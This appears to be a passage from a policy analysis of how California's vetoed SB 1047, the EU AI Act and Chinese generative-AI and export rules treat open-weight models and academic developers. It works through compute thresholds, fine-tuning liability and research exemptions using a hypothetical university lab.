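Before training a covered model, its developer would have had to secure it, build in the ability to shut it down and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also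 counted. The developer would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. It would have been barred from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, directly or through a derivative.

For developers of open-weight models, this last rule was more restrictive than the shutdown requirement. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so a developer whose model was dangerous without safeguards would have found it hard to justify publishing the weights.

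The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. This resembles the marginal-risk test that NTIA applied in the same year, but the bill's baseline was stricter because it left out other covered models. If one covered open model already provided instructions for a weapon, the developer of the next could not have used that fact to claim the exclusion.

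### One published model and three modified versions

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a market cost of $150 million, or 75 cents per 10^18 operations. SB 1047 would cover the model. The company publishes the weights, and three groups then fine-tune the model at the same price per operation.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Operations | Cost | Who has the developer's duties |
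|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, the imaginary university lab | 10^22 | $7,500 | The original company |
| A start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $15 million | The original company |
| A large software firm | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | The software firm, for its own version |

The software firm exceeds both thresholds, so its version is a new covered model. The firm needs its own protocol before it starts fine-tuning and its own risk assessment before release. Under the 25% rule of early June, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 operations, and the original company would have remained responsible.

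The start-up exceeds the cost threshold but not the compute threshold, so it is not a developer. The sponsors' public explanations made this case less clear. *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to critics in Congress, put responsibility on anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, without mentioning the compute threshold.

Larkfield has no duties under the bill. Calvin described the $10 million floor as permanent, meaning that no agency could later impose duties on small projects. But the amendment that added the floor seems to have introduced a drafting error. In the final definitions, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, Larkfield's version is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The same would be true of the software firm's version if falling prices brought its fine-tuning cost below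 $10 million.

Even on that reading, the original company would keep some duties alongside the software firm's. Its tests must address changes that others make after training. The bill defines these to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and sets no minimum cost for them. The company must also consider whether someone could use its model to create another covered model that causes critical harm.

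If a criminal used Larkfield's version to attack a power grid and caused $600 million in damage, Larkfield could still be sued under other laws, which the bill leaves in place. To win penalties from the company, the Attorney General would have to show that it had violated the bill, for example by testing carelessly or by releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. The company's model must also have materially enabled the attack. If the criminal could have done as much damage without it, the company would not be responsible. The company would have a good defence if, before release, it had asked experts to fine-tune the model for hacking and they had found little danger. The Center for AI Policy's draft imposed strict liability, so the company would have had to pay even if it had been careful.

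A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, which is $15 million here, and later violations up to 30%. A court could also award damages. The company could not use its download terms to pass this liability on to Larkfield, because the bill voids contracts that shift liability to people in exchange for access to a model.

The company would not have to shut down Larkfield's copy or report incidents involving it. It would still need yearly reviews, audits and statements of compliance, and the statements would be required as long as the model "remain[s] in commercial or public use". That could be indefinitely for published weights, since the developer cannot end their use. A company can absorb this cost more easily than a nonprofit whose project grant has run out.

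The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could answer for so much of what others do, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. The company's guidance said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less text. A fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore left the original developer responsible for a very wide range of changes.

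One remedy was to let a regulator adjust the threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. But lowering the threshold would have turned small research groups into regulated developers, which the $10 million floor ruled out in August. A relative test, such as the 25% rule or the one the European Union later adopted, has the same difficulty because removing a safeguard takes a tiny fraction of the original compute.

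### The objections of academics and open-source developers

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, became the bill's best-known academic opponent. In a commentary for *Fortune*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish original developers for misuse they could not predict. She also thought a "kill switch" would deter people from building on models that someone might later delete. She argued that universities would suffer too, because computer science students would lose access to the open-weight models they learn from.

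Her essay appeared on 6 August, after the committee had narrowed the shutdown rule. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Gary Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the rule did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The June text was still slightly ambiguous because it applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The final bill applied them to both, which fully resolved the objection. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, still cited the difficulty of making an "off switch" work for open-source code. His argument was stronger when he said that open-source developers cannot track what others change and that complying would remain a significant burden.

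The amendments only partly met the objection about liability. In August, Mozilla, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that they supported responsible AI development but feared harm to the open-source community (Mozilla, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, predicted in a letter on the committee Democrats' website that large companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them. The "reasonable care" standard and the requirement of material enablement reduced that risk. The $10 million floor protected those who spent less than that on modifying a model, but the original developer remained responsible for their versions.

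Mowshowitz defended this allocation. He argued that because safeguards are trivial to undo, the law would in effect have no rules for open models if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility. His argument justifies making the developer test the effects of cheap modifications before publishing a model. It doesn't show that companies would have accepted the legal risk and kept publishing. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can check the prediction that they would have stopped.

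Li conceded that academic models fell below the compute and cost thresholds, but warned that universities would be covered if public investment in their research grew. Larkfield's model, for example, was far below the compute threshold. Mowshowitz thought a developer that could spend $100 million on one model had no excuse for failing to comply. He was right about direct duties in 2024, but Li's warning concerned later years, and the final bill had no research exemption. A private university that crossed the thresholds would have had the same duties as a company. A public one might have been exempt, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and its definition of that word listed only individuals, businesses and nongovernmental organisations.

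Some academics supported the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Bengio (2024) expected it to encourage research on AI safety. The committee's list of supporters also included Chapman University and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Wiener gave researchers and open developers some influence over future rules. The nine-member board that would have approved new thresholds had two seats for academic AI experts and one for a member of the open-source community.

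### CalCompute

The bill also proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In the February version, California's Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create it, mainly for research on the safe deployment of large models. In August, Wiener moved the project towards the University of California, and Calvin said the change would help academic and open-source researchers who lack large-scale computing.

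The final text provided for a group of 14 to plan CalCompute, drawn from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical experts. The group would have had to report by January 2026 on CalCompute's cost, possible funding, management and rules for choosing projects. CalCompute would have included a cloud platform that it owned and hosted, and staff to run the platform and support its users. The bill set no budget or size for CalCompute, and these provisions would have taken effect only if the legislature funded them.

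Such a machine could have eased the computing shortage Li complained of, but it would not have paid for audits or legal advice. A large enough grant of time on it could also have pushed an academic model over the cost threshold. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers using enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. This applied to clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, a rate at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days. A private university with a cluster of that size would have had to screen its own researchers. The University of California might again have been exempt as a public body.

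### The veto

Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had warned in mid-September of a "chilling effect" on AI development and said he didn't want California to lose its dominance of the field. He vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's reliance on model size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities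 were developing.

None of these reasons directly concerned openness or academic research. Newsom's veto message does not mention open-source models, the shutdown rule or the burden on universities, nor does it discuss modified models or who should be responsible for them. He credited research institutions with part of California's success and expressed concern about innovation in general.

Addressing his two main criticisms would also affect open developers in opposite ways. A law that covered dangerous small models would apply to more of what universities and nonprofits build, including models like Larkfield's that SB 1047 did not cover. If a law instead based duties on the setting in which a system operates, more of them would fall on the hospital or bank using it and fewer on a developer that cannot know where its weights end up.

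Newsom announced that several academics, including Li, would lead a study of the risks and abilities of leading models, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, revived CalCompute but did not require developers to be able to shut down their models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes.

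## The European Union's exemptions for open-source models and research

The European Union's AI Act entered into force almost two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Like the Californian bill, it requires no licence for general-purpose AI models. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their most powerful models and meet a set of duties, but they can train and publish these models without waiting for approval. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers and can demand changes or impose fines afterwards. Unlike SB 1047, the Act has explicit exemptions for open-source models and for research. However, the open-source exemption removes only some of the paperwork, and a university may lose the research exemption when it publishes its model's weights.

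### Two tiers of duties

The duties fall on the "provider", whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and makes it available in the EU under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The definition includes public authorities, so a public university could not claim to fall outside it, though it might have under SB 1047. The provider's location does not matter. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, and the repository's host is not. The coordinator of a consortium that releases a model is usually the provider. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

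The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test in the guidelines, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. A model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess does not qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations. The Commission first proposed a different compute figure, but changed it after deciding that several of its reference models, all below 10^23 operations, were unrepresentative because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

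The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure.

| Training compute | Usual status | What a provider owes if it publishes the model under a free licence |
|---|---|---|
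| Up to 10^23 operations | Not a general-purpose model | None of these duties |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | General-purpose model | A copyright policy, a summary of the training data, and cooperation with regulators |
| Above 10^25 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All the duties in both tiers |

Larkfield's model, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, is just inside the upper tier. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. If the lab stopped training after 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, it would use 9.6 × 10^24 operations and the model would be in the lower tier. But the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model, so another 5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25. The lab must also count the computation it used to generate private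 artificial training text, including text it discarded. This rule settles one of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build the model into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties and the need for a representative, but providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

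To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and other parameters, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. Firms that adopt the model therefore still get much of the information the second duty would have given them. The provider does not have to publish its training code or data, so a model can qualify even if outsiders cannot reproduce it.

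To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a provider must release the model's files under terms that let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider may ask for credit, require people to share modified versions on similar terms, verify users' identities, and prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided these restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. The European Commission rules out terms that forbid redistribution or require large businesses to get separate permission. Meta's Llama terms require such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

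A research-only licence also fails the test. If Larkfield allowed only non-commercial use, perhaps because its funders didn't want companies to profit from public money, it would have to write the technical documentation after all.

Charging for a model also ends the exemption, and the guidelines define charging broadly. It includes giving the model to academics for free but making businesses pay, releasing a model that does not work without paid support, and offering the model only through the provider's own site, where people must pay or look at advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs the data strictly for the model's security. Larkfield could keep the exemption if it checked downloaders' identities for security reasons, but not if it collected their addresses to advertise its courses. A company can still give away a model and sell optional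 support or a premium version with more features.

Providers of open-source models still have copyright duties because an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled other people's rights. Under EU law, rights holders can reserve their works from text and data mining, and providers must have a policy for identifying and respecting those reservations. Larkfield has to put this policy in place before it collects text from the web, since removing a work's influence from a finished model is difficult. For models on the market before August 2025, the Commission does not require retraining or "unlearning" where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

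The exemption from technical documentation saves an academic lab less work than it appears to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers such things as architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption. A lab that writes detailed papers about its models has already done much of this work. It is more likely to need a lawyer for the duties that remain.

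### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

Lawmakers justified the exemption by the transparency that open release provides. Transparency reduces the need for documentation of how a model works, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, accordingly states that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from its obligations. The provider of such a model must supply the documentation and meet the additional safety duties.

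Larkfield can argue that its model does not belong in the most advanced tier when it notifies the European Commission, which it must do within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. It can normally work this out before training starts. The Commission places the burden of proof on the provider and considers actual or forecast test results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to move a model out of the tier.

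Larkfield would probably have a good case. Its model exceeds the threshold by only 20%, and in 2024 Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model already used about three times as much compute as Larkfield's. The comparison should also become easier over time, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. If the Commission agrees, the model returns to the lower tier and the open-source exemption becomes available again. But the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so a lab that waits until the week of release to file may have to either delay publication or prepare the full safety work. A licence would impose that delay on every provider, whereas this process delays only those that cannot or do not want to comply in the meantime.

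### The research exemptions and the act of publishing

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research in two ways. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. This second exclusion applies equally to companies and universities. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

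Larkfield can therefore train its model, experiment on it and write papers about the results under the research exclusions. Once it publishes the weights, the exclusion for work before release no longer applies. The European Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and a free download can qualify just as a sale can.

The exclusion for purely scientific models might still apply, but an open release makes it hard to claim, because a free and open-source licence would let a bank build Larkfield's model into a commercial product on the first day. The lab could support its claim by allowing only research use, but it would then lose the open-source exemption. A university therefore has to decide which exemption it is relying on before it writes the release terms.

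Under the Act, a model is supplied on the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not money changes hands. A university that posts a model for other scientists, with no business partner and nothing to sell, could counter that it is not engaged in commerce. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act does not account for how AI researchers work, and the European Commission acknowledges requests for more detail on how the research exemptions apply in practice. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a cautious lab would prepare a copyright policy and a training summary before publishing.

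Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that are never publicly released. The Commission's guidelines include models used in internal processes that affect people's rights, so a university could become a provider by using its own unpublished model to assess applications from students.

The early notice for large models is also in tension with the research exclusions, because the Commission may expect a notification before training is complete, while Article 2 excludes development work that precedes release. A lab that intends to release its model should assume it has to notify, but a lab training a model only to study it has a reasonable argument for waiting, at least until it decides to release the weights.

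### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act says that people may modify a model into a new one, but not when the modifier becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's answer is that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkfield's model the threshold is

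(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^24 operations.

The firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens uses 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about 1/33,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold by further training all the parameters, it would need about 3.3 trillion tokens, a third of what Larkfield used. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant tier's threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

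Because the test is relative, it can reach academic groups that work on small models. Suppose a university takes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 1.26 × 10^23 operations, and trains it on 1 trillion more. That takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, exactly a third. The guidelines also give a formula based on hardware,

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

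The training would take about 15 days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. A well-equipped department could do this much training, and any more would make the department a provider. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary would have to cover only its own changes, and it could use the open-source exemption.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a modified version above the threshold does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the European threshold of one third is about 6.7 × 10^25, compared with SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. The European test would therefore leave the original developer responsible for more of the largest fine-tuning projects.

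The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the systemic risk. By implication, the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications, including cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Providers of open models therefore have good reason to test modified versions of a model before releasing it. But if three firms in turn each add a quarter of the original compute, the last version may differ greatly from the first even though no firm reaches the one-third threshold. The Commission could still apply its broader test of whether a change was significant. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and expects the number to grow.

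### Safety duties for open models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies by other means. The Commission warns that such providers may face more requests for information and access.

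Before publication, Larkfield can do much of what the Code requires, including testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (a wiki article), a signatory is excused only if no qualified evaluator is available or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exception requires detailed knowledge of the other model, which developers typically have only for their own models, so a company that has released models before can use it more easily than a lab releasing its first.

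Other measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the Code calls for safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". A company that hosts its model can add a filter when it discovers a new danger, but Larkfield cannot add one to copies already downloaded. Its mitigations therefore have to withstand modification from the start, or the model has to be acceptably safe without them. The Code does list staged access as a possible mitigation.

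The Code's cybersecurity rules require developers to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, because secrecy has no purpose afterwards. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download. This exemption is a version of the marginal-risk argument, and it could save a small lab considerable expense.

Incident reporting continues after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and signatories must keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. Larkfield can report only the incidents that others tell it about. The ten-year requirement could last longer than the lab's research grant, and perhaps longer than the lab itself.

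The Act does not prohibit open weights in the upper tier, but it expressly subjects open models with systemic risk to the same duties as closed ones. In practice, a provider that can make a model's risk acceptable only by monitoring its users could not publish the weights and comply. This resembles the final version of SB 1047, which barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but under the Act a regulator can question the provider's judgement of the risk.

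### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A recall would remove Larkfield's official download but not the copies people already have. Open models are easier to evaluate because the AI Office can download the weights. The Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and enforcement proceedings on 20 July 2026 (Sorainen, 2026).

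Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, the ceiling is the 3%. For Larkfield, 3% of $40 million is only $1.2 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, which is more than a third of its yearly budget and far higher in proportion to its means than a large company's. The Commission must consider the circumstances of each case and may reduce a fine for a provider that has followed the Code, so a nonprofit that made an honest mistake would be unlikely to face the maximum.

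The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems built into certain regulated products, to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025, including Meta's Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The European Commission had said it would try informal compliance dialogues first and use formal powers where those fell short. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October the Commission faced criticism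 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). With so few staff, the office has reason to concentrate on the largest providers, which would leave a lab like Larkfield with less scrutiny but also less help.

Among open-model developers, Mistral AI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused in July 2025, PPC Land reported, but the Act still applies to it. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus, an open model, designed it with the Act's requirements in mind. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). That information included the training-data summary, one of the two main duties that still apply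 to open-source providers.

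## China's permission rules for public AI services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Seven central government departments issued the measures jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They have no compute threshold, so they cover even a small model behind a public chatbot and exempt a model of any size that stays in the laboratory. A university is therefore exempt until it offers a service to the public, whereas in the European Union it may lose its research exemption when it uploads a model's weights.

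### How far the filing works as permission

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The quoted phrase is broad enough to include most general chatbots. Article 17 does not require providers to wait for a decision. The filing procedure comes from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after a service starts and give the authority 30 working days to record a complete filing. Article 23 requires providers to obtain administrative permits where other laws call for them, which suggests that the drafters did not regard the filing as a permit.

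In practice, large providers have waited for approval before opening their chatbots to the public. Baidu limited access to its chatbot Ernie Bot for months and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, when news agencies reported that the government had approved it. For big public chatbots, the filing has worked much like a licence to launch, although the text of the rules describes something closer to registration. The filing does not grant permission to train or publish a model.

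The authorities can also order corrections to services that are already running, and suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

### The research clause and universities

Article 2 excludes companies, "education and research institutions" and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology", provided they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The exclusion depends on whether an organisation offers such services to the public, so it applies equally to a company's research department and a university.

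The government's first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, and that the final text dropped "develops". Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the change greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development. The change also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI only internally.

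For a Chinese university, the text leads to these results:

| What the university does | Do the Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model of any size and publishes a paper about it | No |
| Lets its staff use the model for internal work | No |
| Posts the weights for others to download | Probably not, because it runs no service |
| Opens a chatbot or an API to the public in China | Yes, and it must also file if the service could influence public opinion |

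The Measures do not define "the public", so a chatbot for 40,000 students is harder to classify than one for a single department. A more common risk for academic groups is the free public demonstration that researchers often put online with a new paper. Article 2 has no exemption for free, temporary or experimental services. A group that wants to avoid the filing can publish the weights without a demonstration.

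### Who has the duties when a developer publishes weights

The Measures do not mention open weights. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API. Model weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so a developer that only uploads them does not fit this definition well. The drafting history supports this reading. According to PwC, the April draft covered those who served the public directly or indirectly, while the final text covers only those who do so directly. A regulator could still argue that a download page is a service, but that would require a strained reading of the definition.

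DeepSeek's R1 shows how the rules divide duties between a model's developer and the provider of a service that uses it. The Chinese company published R1's weights in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. DeepSeek also ran R1 in its own chatbot, so it was the provider of that service. In February the technology company Tencent added R1 to its chatbot, Yuanbao. Because Tencent operates Yuanbao, it is the provider and must sign agreements with registered users, label generated images and video, handle complaints, stop and report illegal output, and act against users who break the law. DeepSeek has none of these duties for Yuanbao.

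Tencent may not need to repeat all of DeepSeek's paperwork to offer a service that uses DeepSeek's model, because Chinese regulators have accepted a simpler local registration from services that directly call a model someone has already filed. A firm that retrains the weights has a weaker case for the simpler registration, because its model is no longer the one on file.

This division gives monitoring and shutdown to a firm that can carry them out, unlike the Center for AI Policy's draft. Tencent can see Yuanbao's traffic and switch the service off, and every other public service in China that uses R1 has its own responsible provider.

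Some duties are still hard for the downstream firm to meet. Under Article 19, regulators can ask a provider to explain the sources of its training data and the rules its workers followed when labelling it. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a technical paper but not the training data, so Tencent could explain little beyond its own changes. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, and Tencent can check this only as far as DeepSeek's disclosures allow.

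The larger gap is that the Measures do not require anyone to test weights before publishing them. They also do not cover people who download a model and run it privately, or services offered only outside China, so an American company that hosts R1 for American customers has no obligations under them. These rules may be enough for a government mainly concerned with what its own public reads, but they do little about someone who uses a private copy to write malicious software, the kind of misuse that American licensing proposals are meant to prevent.

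### The scholars' Model AI Law

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, an academic proposal with no legal force, would create a permit system that begins earlier, at development. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, proposed it. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

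The proposal would require a permit only for activities on a "negative list". According to Webster's (2023) summary in *Forum*, the list in the first version, of August 2023, covered certain kinds of AI development, so a university could need permission for research that the Interim Measures do not cover. The latest version, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (June 2025), keeps the negative list as the basis of a combined system of licences and registration, with the burden adjusted to the risk. The number of academic projects that need a permit would depend almost entirely on what the regulator put on the list.

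Open-source developers get lighter treatment, mostly through support. Global Times reported in *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) that the second version had already added detail on open-source AI. Zhou and colleagues list open-source incentives, tax relief and outside evaluation services as ways to help small and medium-sized firms. Such support makes open development cheaper, but it would not help a developer whose project is on the list and whose application fails.

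The latest version also has a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, particularly where it is uncertain who or what caused the harm. The cause is often uncertain when a modified copy of published weights does harm, and the Center for AI Policy's draft could have made the original lab strictly liable for such harm. But MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025), which covers an updated academic proposal, describes the safe harbor as protecting service providers accused of infringement. It might not protect a university that publishes weights but runs no service.

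### Moves in 2026 to control open releases

In 2026 Chinese officials began to consider regulating the release of weights itself. In May a group of legal experts proposed three levels of control for open-source AI, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. For the most sensitive frontier models, the proposal would ban public release or allow it only inside China. A domestic-only release of weights would be hard to enforce, because anyone with a copy could send it abroad.

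The same report described meetings in which the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models, open and closed, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The sources did not know whether or when limits would come. Then in July President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading this as an unconditional endorsement, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to cause a clampdown, because the best models need expensive hardware and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

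On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. For large models, the restriction would start at 2 trillion parameters, Caixin (财新网, 2026), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, reported. The ministry's answers to journalists, in CCTV News' (央视新闻) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), explain how the draft would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

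| How the developer shares the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| It has already published the technology | Outside the controls |
| It publishes a new open release | An export, with an automatic licence |
| It installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
| It installs the model on other servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
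| It offers the model through an API, a website or an app | Not an export of the model |

An automatic licence is close to registration. The ministry says exporters could in most cases go ahead as soon as they report. But the developer would have to apply before uploading the weights, and the government would then have a procedure it could later make stricter. The draft also treats publishing a model to the whole world more leniently than installing it for one foreign customer. The ministry says this is to support open-source development, and security alone does not explain the difference.

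The automatic licence would not cover technologies on the prohibited list, which would include AI-driven generation of malicious code. Developers cannot get a licence to export these technologies, so a lab that built a model around one would apparently have no lawful way to publish it.

Parameters are also a poor substitute for training compute. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their parameters for each token. Suppose one has 2.1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It takes

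6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations.

A conventional model with 400 billion parameters takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations on the same text, eight times as many. If the draft counts all parameters, only the first model is restricted. Larkfield's model, with 200 billion parameters, would be far below the threshold.

The draft gives universities no general exemption, but its controls exclude technology that has entered the public domain through academic papers. Joint research that uses foreign resources would qualify for an automatic licence.

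Under the Ministry of Commerce's (商务部) announcement (2026), anyone who exports a listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad, must register first. This temporary rule has applied since the day of the announcement and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Registrants must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. Unlike a company selling to one customer, a lab that posts a file for anyone to download cannot know most of this.

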